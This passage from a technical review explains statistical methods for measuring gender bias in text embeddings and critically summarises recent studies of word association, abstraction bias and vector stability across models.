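3. **Leave out one word at a time.** Recompute d without each target word in turn, and then without each gendered pair. With eight words per set, this takes 24 runs. Report the lowest and highest d. If removing one word changes the sign, the result is mainly about that word. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* offers a useful model for individual words, with the minimum, median and maximum score over all gendered pairs and ten trained embeddings.
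4. **Resample to get an interval.** Draw target words with replacement from each set, and gendered pairs with replacement from the list of pairs, then recompute the score. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form an approximate interval. With eight words it is rough, and the limit of 2 on d distorts it, so also give an interval for the difference between the mean association scores. Anyone who trains their own embeddings can add variation from the text and the seed. Antoniak and Mimno, for instance, retrained their models on 20 resampled versions of each collection.
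5. **Compare with random words.** Keep the target sets, replace the male and female terms with random lists of the same length, and count how often d is at least as far from zero as the real one. The random lists should be as coherent as real ones. Antoniak and Mimno built theirs from a random word and its four nearest neighbours. This control complements the permutation test, which shuffles the target words and leaves the gendered words unchanged.
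6. **Correct for the number of tests.** Holm's method compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. The three original gender results in GloVe, with p-values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.018, all pass when m = 3. Running the same three tests at four layers makes m = 12, and the smallest p-value then has to be below 0.0042. Count every layer, correction and word list that could have supplied the headline result, including those left out of the final report.

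## What the tests find in the embeddings of recent models

Most studies of recent embedding models score words one at a time instead of comparing two target sets. This lets researchers cover a whole vocabulary, but the results then depend on where the boundary between "male" and "female" falls in each model. The studies disagree about whether most words lean towards men or women, but they agree much more about which words lean furthest in each direction.

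### Scoring one word at a time

The single-category version of the test, SC-WEAT, is the variant that Caliskan and colleagues applied to occupations in 2017. It compares one word w with two sets of gendered terms:

SC-WEAT(w, A, B) = [(mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A) − (mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B)] / (standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all x in A and B together)

If A contains the female terms, a positive score means that the word is more strongly associated with them than with the male terms. The numerator is the association score s(w, A, B). The denominator, unlike WEAT's, measures how much the word's cosines vary from one gendered term to the next. A word therefore scores high if nearly all the female terms are closer to it than nearly all the male ones, however small the margin.

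Suppose a word has cosines of 0.31 and 0.30 with two female terms, and 0.29 and 0.28 with two male terms. The averages differ by 0.02 and the standard deviation of the four cosines is 0.011, so the score is 1.79. Another word has cosines of 0.50 and 0.20 with the female terms, and 0.30 and 0.20 with the male terms. Its averages differ by 0.10, five times as much, but its score is only 0.82 because its cosines vary more.

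The permutation test also changes, shuffling the gendered terms between A and B instead of the target words. With eight terms in each set, a random division gives a score of at least 0.8 in either direction about 12% of the time. Some words will therefore have scores conventionally labeled "large" by chance, which matters when a study scores thousands of words.

### Which way a whole vocabulary leans

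Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo (2025), in *Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models*, applied SC-WEAT to five embedding models from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, whose model is BGE. Following a 2022 analysis of older embeddings, they scored the 100,000 most frequent words in GloVe's vocabulary, leaving out function words, very short words and anything containing digits. They used GloVe only to choose the words. For the gendered terms, they used the eight male and eight female terms from the original maths and arts test.

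They also built two shorter lists. For technology, they found the 10,000 words in each model most similar to the names of twelve companies, such as Google and Nvidia, and kept the 622 that all five models shared. The same procedure with the names of 50 leading universities gave 1,120 words. The table shows the percentage of words that lean towards men, however weakly; the rest lean towards women.

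| Model | Top 100 words | Top 1,000 | Top 10,000 | Top 100,000 | Technology words | University words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 | 86 | 79 | 66 | 54 or 46 | 48 | 47 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 38 | 36 | 33 | 37 | 31 | 23 |
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | 79 | 71 | 66 | 67 | 81 | 61 |
| Google text-embedding-004 | 69 | 72 | 70 | 71 | 81 | 81 |
| Microsoft E5-large-v2 | 83 | 80 | 81 | 86 | 90 | 82 |

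The paper gives contradictory figures for BGE on the full list. Its chart and text give 54% male, but its table of counts puts 53,631 words on the female side.

Chuthamsatid and colleagues conclude that models become less biased as the list grows, because the male share falls towards half. Only BGE and Cohere clearly follow this pattern. A model with an even split can still be very biased, since half the words could lean strongly towards men and the other half strongly towards women. In BGE, which is close to an even split, 25% of the 100,000 words score at least 0.8 in either direction, only slightly less than the 29% in Microsoft's very lopsided model.

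The overall lean may have little to do with stereotypes. As before, â and b̂ are the averages of the scaled vectors in A and B, here the female and male terms. Let m be the average of all the words' scaled vectors. Then

mean of s(w, A, B) over the whole vocabulary = m · (â − b̂)

If a model's average vector, m, lies closer to the male terms, most words will score as male whatever they mean. The effect can be large in a crowded model, where m is long. Subtracting m before computing cosines would remove most of the effect, but Chuthamsatid and colleagues describe no such correction. An ordinary WEAT avoids the problem because this offset doesn't change its effect size, d.

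In OpenAI's model, almost two thirds of the words lean towards women. Training text that treats men as the default human being doesn't explain this, though it is one possible explanation for a general lean towards men in other models.

Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Text Embedding Models*, had already found large differences of this kind. They scored about 60 professions in nine models by subtracting each profession's similarity to "man" from its similarity to "woman", and did the same with "boy" and "girl". Every profession leaned towards women in Llama-2-70b, a text-generating model, while most leaned towards men in BERT-large. "Construction worker" was among the most female professions in Llama-2-70b. No familiar stereotype would predict that result, but a general offset could explain it. Most professions also leaned towards women in text-embedding-ada-002, an earlier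 OpenAI model, so the female lean in OpenAI's embeddings isn't limited to one model or one word list.

The offset also affects the results for technology and higher education. Chuthamsatid and colleagues report that both sets of words lean towards men in the Cohere, Google and Microsoft models. In each model, about 55% of the technology words score at least 0.5 towards men, and fewer than 8% score that high towards women. For university words, the share scoring at least 0.5 towards men is 31% for Cohere, 58% for Google and 45% for Microsoft.

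By the same threshold, however, 39%, 50% and 51% of the whole vocabulary lean towards men in these models. Technology words lean towards men more often than words overall in all three, but only by four or five percentage points in Google's and Microsoft's. University words do so less often than words overall in Cohere's and Microsoft's models. The paper's conclusion about universities holds if words are compared with a neutral point of zero, but not if they are compared with the rest of the vocabulary, which is the fairer comparison if the question is whether universities in particular are associated with men.

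### Themes and professions

To find out what the gendered words are about, Chuthamsatid and colleagues took the 1,000 most frequent words associated with each gender that had a score of at least 0.5 and a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the stricter condition, because with eight terms per set it requires a score of about 0.85. They sorted each group of words into eleven clusters and had GPT-3.5 name the clusters.

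All five models had clusters of female names and of fashion or beauty words on the female side, and clusters of male names on the male side. Four had a female cluster about health or medicine, and four had a male cluster about sport. Clusters of sexual content appeared on the female side in the Cohere, Google and Microsoft models, and on the male side in none. The link between women and sexual content is a clearer case of possible representational harm than the link between women and fashion, because it concerns how a model portrays women rather than what they buy or do.

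Technology was less consistent. It was a male theme for Cohere and Google and a female one for BGE, while OpenAI's model had "Programming & Development" on the male side and "Technology & Software" on the female side. Business also appeared on both sides. GPT-3.5's labels loosely describe mixed clusters, so differences between models may come partly from the labeling.

The models also partly agree about professions. Rakivnenko and colleagues found that caring and domestic roles such as "nurse" and "homemaker" generally leaned towards women, and leadership roles such as "CEO", "manager" and "boss" towards men. "Nurse" was among the three professions most strongly associated with women in the AI21, Amazon, BGE, Cohere and OpenAI models. "Manager" was the profession most strongly associated with men in the OpenAI model and among the top three in the Amazon, BGE and Cohere models.

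The gender associated with other professions varied. "Sheriff" was among the professions most strongly associated with women in the BGE model, a version built for Chinese that the researchers tested on English words. BERT-large associated "broadcaster" with women and "tailor" with men, and both were among its strongest associations. Results also depended on which pair of gendered words was used. In Cohere's model, "lawyer", "accountant" and "cleaner" were more strongly associated with "man" than with "woman", but more with "girl" than with "boy".

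Rakivnenko and colleagues also rank the models by the size of their scores. AI21's model ranged from about −0.02 for "captain" to 0.035 for "nurse", while Amazon's reached 0.15 for "secretary", which they take to mean that Amazon's is more sharply biased. But their scores are raw differences in similarity, and *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026), an audit of embedding models for use in recruitment, warns that the size of raw cosines varies between model families for reasons unrelated to bias. AI21's vectors may be closer together, which would shrink every difference. The order of professions within a model is more informative than the size of the scores, and a general offset does not affect it.

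### Warmth, competence and a test in Hindi

*Profiling Bias in LLMs* (Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues, 2024) instead compares women and men directly on a psychological scale. It uses the stereotype content model, a theory in social psychology that people judge others mainly by warmth and competence. Stereotypes tend to present women as warmer and men as more competent.

Schuster and colleagues studied twelve language models, including four versions of Llama 3, two of Gemma, GPT-2 and BERT. Their procedure for each model was as follows:

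1. Collect words for high warmth, such as "friendliness", and low warmth, such as "unfriendly", and do the same for competence. Put each word into sentences that don't mention gender, and average its vectors over the sentences and over all the layers.
2. Subtract the average vector of the low words from that of the high words. This gives one direction for warmth and one for competence.
3. Put 100 common female and 100 common male first names into neutral templates such as "This is Mary", and compute each name's position along the two directions.
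4. Compare the female and male names with t-tests.

In ten of the twelve models, female names scored higher on warmth and male names scored higher on competence. In GPT-Neo, female names scored higher on both, and in OLMo the difference in competence was not significant. The pattern was weaker for nine pairs of gendered terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". In the Llama 3 models, these terms differed significantly in warmth but not in competence. Nine words per group give the test little statistical power, but names differ in more than gender, so the larger sample of names isn't necessarily the better test.

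Schuster and colleagues tested the two scales by classifying words that were not used to build them. For competence, accuracy was between 0.67 and 0.84 in eleven models but only 0.33 in GPT-Neo, which is worse than guessing. GPT-Neo's accuracy rose to 0.71 when they moved the dividing line from zero to the average score, so its embeddings did separate the words, but zero was the wrong boundary. Comparing female names with male names avoids this problem because it uses only the difference between the groups.

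In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026) used an association test to measure whether male words lay closer than female words to short sentences containing stereotypically male adjectives and verbs, such as "brave" and "command", relative to stereotypically female ones. The effect size d was 0.94 in English and 0.93 in Hindi.

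These figures describe IndicSBERT, a sentence-embedding model for Indian languages, not the six chat models in the study. Kumar and colleagues were testing whether IndicSBERT could detect gender stereotypes before using it to score the chat models' stories. They chose it over another embedding model, LaBSE, partly because it separated male and female language more clearly, and this choice would tend to favour a high d.

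The close match between the two languages is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kumar and colleagues translated the Hindi lists from the English ones, and multilingual models are designed to give translations similar vectors. Hindi adjectives and verbs can also change form with gender, so part of the Hindi effect could come from grammar. The result shows that this model contains gender associations in both languages, but not that Hindi and English texts are equally stereotyped.

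### Male words and abstract words

In the largest recent study, *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) looked for a pattern across the whole vocabulary rather than in chosen topics. They compared the gender associations of about 100,000 English words and phrases with human ratings of how concrete they are, from 1 (most abstract) to 5 (most concrete). They used twelve models, from word2vec to recent embedding models.

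They built a gender axis instead of running WEAT, using five word pairs: man/woman, him/her, he/she, male/female and boy/girl. They scaled each vector to length 1, subtracted the female vector from the male one in each pair, averaged the five differences and scaled the result to length 1. A term's gender score is its cosine with this axis, and a positive score means the term is more strongly associated with men than with women.

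With male terms in A and female terms in B, this score equals the association score s(w, A, B) divided by the length of â − b̂, which is constant within each model. The method differs from WEAT in the next step, where Guilbeault and Desikan correlate the gender scores of all the terms with their concreteness. A correlation doesn't change if every score shifts by the same amount or is multiplied by the same positive number, so neither a general lean towards one gender nor a difference in scale can produce the result.

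In all twelve models, terms more strongly associated with men tended to be more abstract. The correlation between male association and concreteness averaged −0.174 and ranged from −0.233 to −0.066. The most feminine tenth of the terms had a mean concreteness of 3.42, compared with 2.83 for the most masculine tenth. For example, among words for acts of communication, "crying", "singing" and "whisper" were at the female, concrete end, and "justify", "condone" and "vindicate" were at the male, abstract end.

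The link between concreteness and gender scores is consistent but weak. A correlation of −0.174 means that concreteness accounts for about 3% of the variation in those scores. The average correlation was −0.252 for phrases and −0.085 for single words. For single words, concreteness accounts for less than 1% of the variation, and one model showed a slight reversal.

Guilbeault and Desikan tested several other explanations. Abstract words tend to be longer and rarer, people learn them later, and more of them are verbs or adverbs. They controlled for word frequency, length, number of meanings, age of acquisition and part of speech, along with three ratings of emotional tone. For the roughly 13,000 single words with all this information, the controls strengthened the average association from −0.063 to −0.099. For phrases, the controls weakened it from −0.247 to −0.106, so these other properties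 accounted for more than half of the association in phrases.

The result also held after they excluded words for people, explicitly gendered terms, function words and names. They then divided the single words into 35 areas of meaning, such as food or communication. In 33 of these areas, the most abstract third of the words leaned more towards men than the most concrete third.

The pattern also appeared in Dutch, Estonian, Mandarin and Persian, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.27. Smaller data sets showed correlations in the same direction in Turkish, Italian, French and Portuguese, but no clear result in Indonesian. The Dutch results also show that the choice of word pairs can reverse the correlation. With five pairs of kinship and other gendered words it was −0.27, but with pronoun pairs it became positive, because the Dutch word for "she" also means "they" and the word for "her" also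 means "hair". The pair for "man" and "woman" alone also gave a positive correlation, of 0.24.

Guilbeault and Desikan suggest that familiar stereotypes, such as the belief that men are better at maths, may be expressions of this general pattern. The correlations are small, so the pattern probably explains little about any one stereotype. It could still affect an association test if one target set is more abstract than the other, as "algebra" and "calculus" arguably are compared with "dance" and "sculpture". A tester can check for this by matching the two sets on concreteness ratings.

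Guilbeault and Desikan also examined the words that people and three chat models gave as free associations. More abstract prompts led to more male-leaning answers, with average correlations of −0.18 for people, −0.22 for Llama 3, −0.18 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and −0.14 for Mistral. The researchers take this as evidence that people and models have absorbed the bias. But abstract prompts probably lead to abstract answers, which the same embedding models score as more male. The correlations could therefore arise even if neither people nor models associate abstract prompts with men.

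### Older and newer models

Guilbeault and Desikan applied the same method to models of very different ages, so their results give the most direct comparison between old and new embeddings. The table shows the correlation between male association and concreteness, so a more negative number means a stronger link between men and abstract terms.

| Model | Type | Single words | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
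| word2vec | Static | −0.115 | −0.322 |
| GloVe | Static | −0.076 | −0.324 |
| fastText | Static | −0.070 | −0.317 |
| ConceptNet Numberbatch | Static | 0.037 | −0.189 |
| BERT | Language model | −0.113 | −0.267 |
| DistilBERT | Language model | −0.042 | −0.278 |
| RoBERTa | Language model | −0.026 | −0.108 |
| GPT-2 | Language model (input table only) | −0.017 | −0.307 |
| MPNet | Older embedding model | −0.057 | −0.235 |
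| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Recent embedding model | −0.150 | −0.180 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | Recent embedding model | −0.209 | −0.232 |
| Nomic Embed v2 | Recent embedding model | −0.182 | −0.267 |

For single words, the three recent embedding models have the strongest correlations, averaging −0.18 compared with −0.05 for the other nine models. For phrases, their correlations are slightly weaker than those of the older models, at −0.23 compared with −0.26. There is no sign of a general decline. The increase for single words does not necessarily mean that newer models are more biased, because better vectors contain less noise, which makes any real correlation easier to detect.

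Association tests give similar evidence, but their results are harder to compare. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* found effect sizes above 1 for job postings in Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding. These are similar to the effect sizes for maths and science in GloVe, but the target texts are completely different. Older studies often found lower scores in BERT and GPT-2 than in GloVe, but the whitening results of Ono and colleagues suggest that much of this apparent improvement arose because the vectors were crowded together.

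A non-significant result in a newer model is also weak evidence of progress. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* tested versions of LaBSE and E5 on 255 gender examples from StereoSet, a benchmark of stereotypes, and found significant bias in only one model, E5-Base-KD. The paper attributes the non-significant results to small samples rather than an absence of bias.

The newest models in these comparisons, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding, both date from 2025. Their results may not carry over to models released in 2026, particularly since models from the same period differ in which gender most of their vocabulary leans toward. To find out whether a new model is less biased than an old one, a tester would have to run both on the same words, with the same correction for crowding, and compare the association scores as well as the effect size d.

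## Comparing the stability of female and male vocabularies

An ordinary effect size cannot show whether a model represents one gender's words less reliably than the other's. In the test on careers and family, where first names are the targets, d combines the male and female names in a single denominator:

d = g / √((σ_X² + σ_Y²)/2 + g²/4)

Here g is the gap between the mean association scores of the two groups, and σ_X and σ_Y are the standard deviations of the scores within each group. The formula assumes groups of equal size and uses the population standard deviation. If g is 0.04 and the two standard deviations are 0.01 and 0.03, d is 1.33 whether the male or the female names have the larger standard deviation.

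A tester has to measure the female and male vocabularies separately. Stability is how little a word's vector or neighbours change when someone retrains the model or resamples the data, while robustness is how little they change when the input changes slightly. The choice of words also matters. "She", "mother" and "Amy" are gendered vocabulary, while "nurse" is at most gender-associated, and a model could represent "she" and "he" equally well and still have an unreliable vector for "nurse".

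Very little evidence directly compares the stability of female and male words. To make that comparison, researchers would retrain a model or alter its input, then measure how far the vectors for matched female and male words move. None of the studies below does this for gendered words in a current model. The closest one uses a recent OpenAI embedding model but tests conversational words that women or men say more often. The others compare where female and male words lie in the embedding space, or how much information their vectors contain, which are only indirectly related to stability.

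### Splitting the score with ML-EAT

Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, divide the association test into three levels. Level 1 is the usual effect size d. Level 2 gives each target set its own effect size. For a target set T, it first averages the cosines of each attribute word x with the whole set:

u(T, x) = mean of cos(t, x) over all t in T

It then compares the two attribute sets:

d(T, A, B) = [(mean of u(T, a) over all a in A) − (mean of u(T, b) over all b in B)] / (standard deviation of u(T, x) over all x in A and B together)

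If T contains a single word, this is the same as SC-WEAT. The permutation test likewise shuffles the attribute words. Level 3 removes the subtraction and the standardisation. For each of the four pairings of a target set with an attribute set, it gives the mean and standard deviation of all the individual cosines. With n target words and m attribute words,

mean(T, A) = (1/nm) × (sum of cos(t, a) over all t in T and a in A)

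and the standard deviation divides the squared deviations by nm − 1.

The table shows levels 2 and 3 for the three gender tests in GloVe. An asterisk marks a significant effect, and standard deviations are in brackets.

| Target set | Level 2 effect size | Mean cosine with A | Mean cosine with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male names | 0.31 | career 0.18 (0.09) | family 0.16 (0.05) |
| Female names | −1.39* | career 0.09 (0.09) | family 0.23 (0.06) |
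| Maths words | 0.38 | male 0.10 (0.09) | female 0.09 (0.09) |
| Arts words (maths test) | −0.33 | male 0.23 (0.07) | female 0.24 (0.08) |
| Science words | 0.83* | male 0.15 (0.07) | female 0.11 (0.08) |
| Arts words (science test) | −0.05 | male 0.22 (0.06) | female 0.22 (0.08) |

The careers result (d = 1.81) comes mostly from the female names, which lie much closer to family words than to career words. Male names are about equally close to both. In the maths test, neither target set leans significantly towards either gender, and the differences in mean cosine are only 0.01. Wolfe and colleagues distinguish nine patterns, since each of the two target sets can lean towards attribute set A, towards attribute set B or towards neither. None of the three gender tests has the pattern that readers usually assume, in which the two target sets lean in opposite directions, such as male names towards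 careers and female names towards family.

They also ran the maths test on embeddings of books from each decade between the 1810s and the 1990s. Arts words leaned significantly towards women only up to the 1930s, and from the 1940s on neither arts nor maths words leaned significantly towards either gender. On its own, the ordinary d would suggest that an old stereotype had returned, because it fell to 0.07 around 1960 and rose to 1.25 in the 1990s.

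Like other single-category scores, level 2 is sensitive to a general offset, which can make both groups of names lean the same way. In the smallest GPT-2 model, both leaned towards careers, with effect sizes of 1.31 for male names and 1.30 for female names. In the largest, GPT-2 XL, both leaned towards family, at −0.81 and −1.02. Level 3 helps explain the result for the smallest model, where all four mean cosines were 0.97 or 0.98, a sign of severe crowding.

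The standard deviations at level 3 are nearly the same for both genders. In the careers test, they are 0.09 and 0.05 for male names and 0.09 and 0.06 for female names. But these deviations measure how much the cosines vary between words in one trained model, not how much the cosines would change in another model. A list that mixes "NASA" with "physics" could have a wide spread even if the model were perfectly stable.

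### Measures for a single vocabulary

The most common measure of stability compares a word's nearest neighbours in two training runs. If N_i(w) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of w in model i, then

overlap(w) = (number of words in both N_i(w) and N_j(w)) / k

With k = 10, a word that keeps seven of its ten neighbours has an overlap of 0.7. With more than two models, the tester averages the overlap over all pairs of models. Comparing the vectors directly would be misleading, because retraining can rotate the whole space, which changes the vectors' coordinates but not the cosines between them. *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings* (Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work by Wendlandt and others that used the consistency of nearest neighbours to compare training methods.

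Overlap also depends on how many words lie at similar distances from the target word. If fifty first names are almost equally close to "Amy", a tiny change in its vector can replace most of its ten nearest neighbors. Repeating the calculation with k = 50 or 100 shows whether a gap in overlap between the female and male vocabularies comes from such near-ties.

Testers can rarely retrain a chat model, but they can measure its robustness. One measure is a word's similarity to itself across contexts. For vectors w₁, …, w_n of the same word in n sentences,

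self-similarity(w) = mean of cos(w_i, w_j) over all pairs of different sentences

A word's similarity to itself across sentences is only meaningful relative to how similar the model's word vectors are in general, so the tester should subtract the average cosine between random words, as Ethayarajh did. The tester should also use the same sentences for both words in a pair. Otherwise "she" could look less consistent than "he" just because the sampled sentences about women were more varied.

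High self-similarity is not always desirable. The vector for "she" should probably change little between sentences, but the vector for "nurse" should change when the sentence makes clear that the nurse is a man.

A third measure compares a word's vector w with its vector w′ after a small change to the input, such as a misspelling or a new template:

change(w) = (1 − cos(w, w′)) / (1 − c)

Here c is the average cosine between random words in that model. The measure is 0 if the alteration has no effect, and 1 if the altered word is no more similar to the original than a random word would be. If cos(w, w′) is 0.97, the measure is 0.30 in a model where c is 0.90, but only 0.04 in a model where c is 0.20. For an association test, the tester should also report how much the word's score changes, |s(w, A, B) − s(w′, A, B)|.

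The same edit can have very different effects on the two vocabularies. Deleting the first letter of "she" produces "he", and deleting the first two of "woman" produces "man", but no deletion turns "he" into "she". Swapping two letters in the middle of a longer word, as in "mohter" and "fahter", is fairer. The tester should count the tokens before and after the edit, since a misspelling that splits one word into three tokens and its partner into two does not disturb both equally.

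Most robustness studies don't give separate figures for female and male words. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, for example, each score combines a female and a male word, so either word could have caused a job title's score to change direction. SD-WEAT has the same limitation.

### A worked comparison

In an invented example, a tester retrains a model several times and computes the average neighbour overlap for five matched pairs of gendered words.

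| Pair | Female word | Male word | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.69 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.620 | 0.672 | 0.052 |

With ten neighbours per word, a gap of 0.052 means that the female words keep about half a neighbour fewer than the male words.

A sign-flip test estimates how likely chance would be to produce a gap at least this large. If gender made no difference, each of the five differences would be as likely to be negative as positive, giving 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns of signs. The observed differences sum to 0.26. Only one other pattern has a sum at least as large, 0.28, which results from making the third difference positive too. The one-sided p-value is therefore 2/32, or 0.0625. The two-sided value of 0.125 is appropriate unless the tester predicted in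 advance that the female words would be less stable.

A t-test on the same differences gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.035, but it assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution, and five differences are too few to check this. The sign-flip test avoids that assumption, but with five pairs it cannot give a two-sided p-value below 2/32, or about 0.063. The tester needs more pairs, and ten would lower the minimum to about 0.002. Retraining the model another hundred times would make each overlap estimate more precise but would not add any words, so it could not establish that the gap holds for female vocabulary in general.

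### Other causes of a gap

Word frequency is the most obvious alternative explanation. The vector of a word that occurs only a few hundred times in the training text depends heavily on those passages, so a different sample or random seed can change it substantially. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* (Bailey, Williams and Cimpian, 2022) cites earlier findings that "he" occurs more often than "she" in news coverage and published books. In a model trained on such text, "he" could be more stable than "she" for that reason alone.

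With enough pairs, a regression can separate the two explanations:

male overlap − female overlap = α + β × ln(male frequency / female frequency) + error

The intercept α estimates the gap for a pair of equally frequent words. Developers rarely publish word counts for a chat model's training text, so the tester may have to use counts from a public web corpus. The tester could instead compare only words of similar frequency. Guilbeault and Desikan did this in their study of abstract words and found that the link between abstractness and men persisted within each fifth of the frequency range.

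Frequency can also distort the association scores themselves, as Ethayarajh and colleagues proved for word2vec and GloVe. A tester who trains such embeddings can check for this by shuffling all the words in the training text and retraining. Shuffling removes any real association but leaves the frequencies unchanged, so any remaining gender score must come from something other than real association.

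Tokenization can also produce a gap, particularly for names. The simplest control is to repeat the comparison using only pairs in which each word is a single token.

Some words have more meanings or functions than their partners. English "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", so it appears in a wider range of positions than either and may have lower self-similarity. The women's names "Rose" and "Grace" are also ordinary words, as are the men's names "Mark" and "Bill". *Is She Even Relevant?* (Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove, 2026) leaves the Dutch words for "she" and "her" out of its word list because they are ambiguous.

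Finally, English speakers use some male words for people in general, as in "man" for humanity or "he" for a person of unknown gender. This gives the model more examples of the male words, which should make their neighbours more stable, but it also puts them in more varied contexts, which should lower their self-similarity. A tester who finds a gap on only one measure should repeat the comparison without these words.

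### The male default

Using male words for people in general is part of a wider pattern that researchers call the male default, in which men are treated as the typical person and women as a special case. In 2022, Caliskan and colleagues scored the GloVe vocabulary with SC-WEAT and found that 77% of the 1,000 most frequent words leaned towards men, compared with 65% of the top 10,000 and 55% of the top 100,000. The pattern in fastText was similar but slightly weaker. Caliskan and colleagues interpret the result as direct evidence of a masculine default in everyday English.

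Word frequency is an alternative explanation here too, because the male share falls steadily as rarer words enter the list. The vectors of frequent words may be shifted towards the male terms regardless of what the words mean. The figures also describe gender-associated words, so they don't show whether "she" or "he" has the more stable vector.

Bailey and colleagues tested the male default more specifically. They took 30 words for people, such as "person", "somebody" and "humanity", and measured their cosine similarity to 38 words for women and 36 words for men. They used fastText embeddings trained on more than 630 billion words of web text. The words for people were closer to the words for men, with an effect size of 0.465. So were 538 personality traits (0.286) and 252 verbs for things people do (0.264).

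The result did not depend on male generics such as "he", because it remained after these words were removed. It also held in GloVe, in embeddings of biomedical text and when any single word was removed.

They then divided traits and verbs into those stereotypical of women and those stereotypical of men. Words for women were closer to the feminine traits than to the masculine ones, with an effect size of 0.344. Words for men were about equally close to both, with a difference of 0.056. The careers test in GloVe has the same asymmetry. Female names are clearly closer to one set of words than to the other, while male names are almost equally close to both. An ordinary WEAT cannot reveal this asymmetry because it subtracts one gender's result from the other's.

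Bailey and colleagues also considered whether less accurate vectors for women's words could explain the main result. They argue that they could not, because the extra noise would have to push in a particular direction. This is not quite right. Random error makes a vector longer without bringing it closer to anything, so it moves all its cosines towards zero. If f is a vector of length 1 and e is an unrelated error of length r, then

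cos(w, f + e) ≈ cos(w, f) / √(1 + r²)

Suppose "person" has a true cosine of 0.20 with both "woman" and "man". An error in the "woman" vector half as long as the vector itself would lower its cosine with "person" to about 0.18, and "person" would seem closer to "man". Unequal stability can therefore produce an association score even when the true associations are equal.

Two of their other findings make this explanation unlikely for their data. Words for men were not significantly more frequent than words for women in the web text, so there is no obvious reason for the female vectors to be noisier. Noise would also shrink the difference between feminine and masculine traits for women's words, yet that difference was larger for women than for men. The male default in these embeddings is probably real, but it describes the words' positions and doesn't measure how stable those positions are.

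### Rare names

Unequal quality in the gendered vocabulary is best documented for names, although the clearest differences involve race as well as gender. In GloVe, Wolfe and colleagues found that African American names had mean cosines between −0.01 and 0.02 with both pleasant and unpleasant words, compared with 0.08 to 0.18 for European American names. They suggest that African American names occurred too rarely in the training text to form associations with either set of words. Random error would also produce cosines close to zero. The ordinary effect sizes, between 1.28 and 1.49, do not show that African American names have almost no association with either set.

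*Unequal Representations* (Lepori, 2020) examined gender and race together. Lepori drew ten names of Black women, ten names of Black men and ten female words such as "woman", and computed the dissimilarity between each pair of vectors. He then correlated these dissimilarities with those predicted by two hypotheses, one that the female words belong with the women's names and one that they belong with the men's. A higher correlation means a better fit. The table shows the average correlations over 100 draws.

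| Model and names | Female words belong with women's names | Female words belong with men's names |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, names of Black people | 0.375 | 0.176 |
| BERT, names of Black people | 0.116 | 0.323 |
| BERT, names of White people | 0.373 | 0.020 |

In BERT, female words fitted better with the names of Black men than with those of Black women. This mismatch did not appear with White names, or with Black names in GloVe. Lepori concluded that BERT's vectors for Black women's names were "semantically impoverished" and did not use them for further tests of bias.

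All the differences are highly significant, but the 100 draws reuse the same names, a problem that also affects CEAT's p-values. The experiment also does not establish the cause. The names may be rare or split into several tokens; both explanations are plausible, and either problem would be easier to correct than a stereotype. Since BERT handled White women's names well, the result does not support the general claim that models represent women's names worse than men's. It does show that a list of White names, like the one in the original careers test, can miss a serious problem.

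Caliskan and colleagues cite a 2021 study of contextual models by Wolfe and Caliskan, which found that rare names have more biased and more overfitted vectors. An overfitted vector depends too much on the few passages where the model saw the name. It may hardly change between sentences, because the model has not learned how the name's context matters. A rare name could then have a higher self-similarity than a common one despite being less well represented, which is a good reason not to rely on self-similarity alone.

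### When "she" doesn't change the vector

To study how a BERT model represents gender in Dutch, Klein and colleagues trained one from scratch on about 26 million words from 508 books. They then trained a linear classifier to separate the contextual vectors of 60 female words from those of their male counterparts, and it was right more than 92% of the time.

Klein and colleagues trained further classifiers on one dimension of the vectors at a time to see where the information lies. Many dimensions were each enough to recognise most male words, but only a few worked well for female words, and the best identified 74% of female words. They infer that the model spreads information about male words across many dimensions and concentrates information about female words in a few. If so, female words might be more vulnerable to changes in those few dimensions, but nobody has tested this in the model.

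The pattern could also come from the classifiers. Their data included at most 200 occurrences of each word, but rarer words may have had fewer. If the female words supplied fewer examples in total, a classifier with little information would mostly predict "male". It would then classify most male words correctly and most female words incorrectly, even in a dimension unrelated to gender.

The second part of the study tests job titles, which are gender-associated words. Klein and colleagues put each title into sentences such as "The woman is a plumber" and checked whether its vector fell on the female or the male side of the classifier. For titles without a female ending, accuracy was only 9% when the subject was a woman and the job was mostly male. Converting all their accuracy figures into the share of vectors on the male side makes the effect of the sentence's subject easier to see.

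| Job title without a female ending | Subject is a man | Subject is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly male occupation | 93% | 91% |
| Mostly female occupation | 40% | 40% |

Replacing the man with a woman barely changed the vectors for these job titles, which is a flaw. A female ending, as in "verpleegster" for a female nurse, had a much larger effect. With such endings, 83% of the titles for mostly male jobs fell on the female side.

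Klein and colleagues left out the classifier's constant term when they scored the job titles, so the boundary between the two sides may be misplaced, which could shift all the percentages. But the titles of mostly female jobs fell on both sides of the boundary, so a strong effect of the subject should still have been visible. A larger model may well use the subject better, since this one was trained on very little text.

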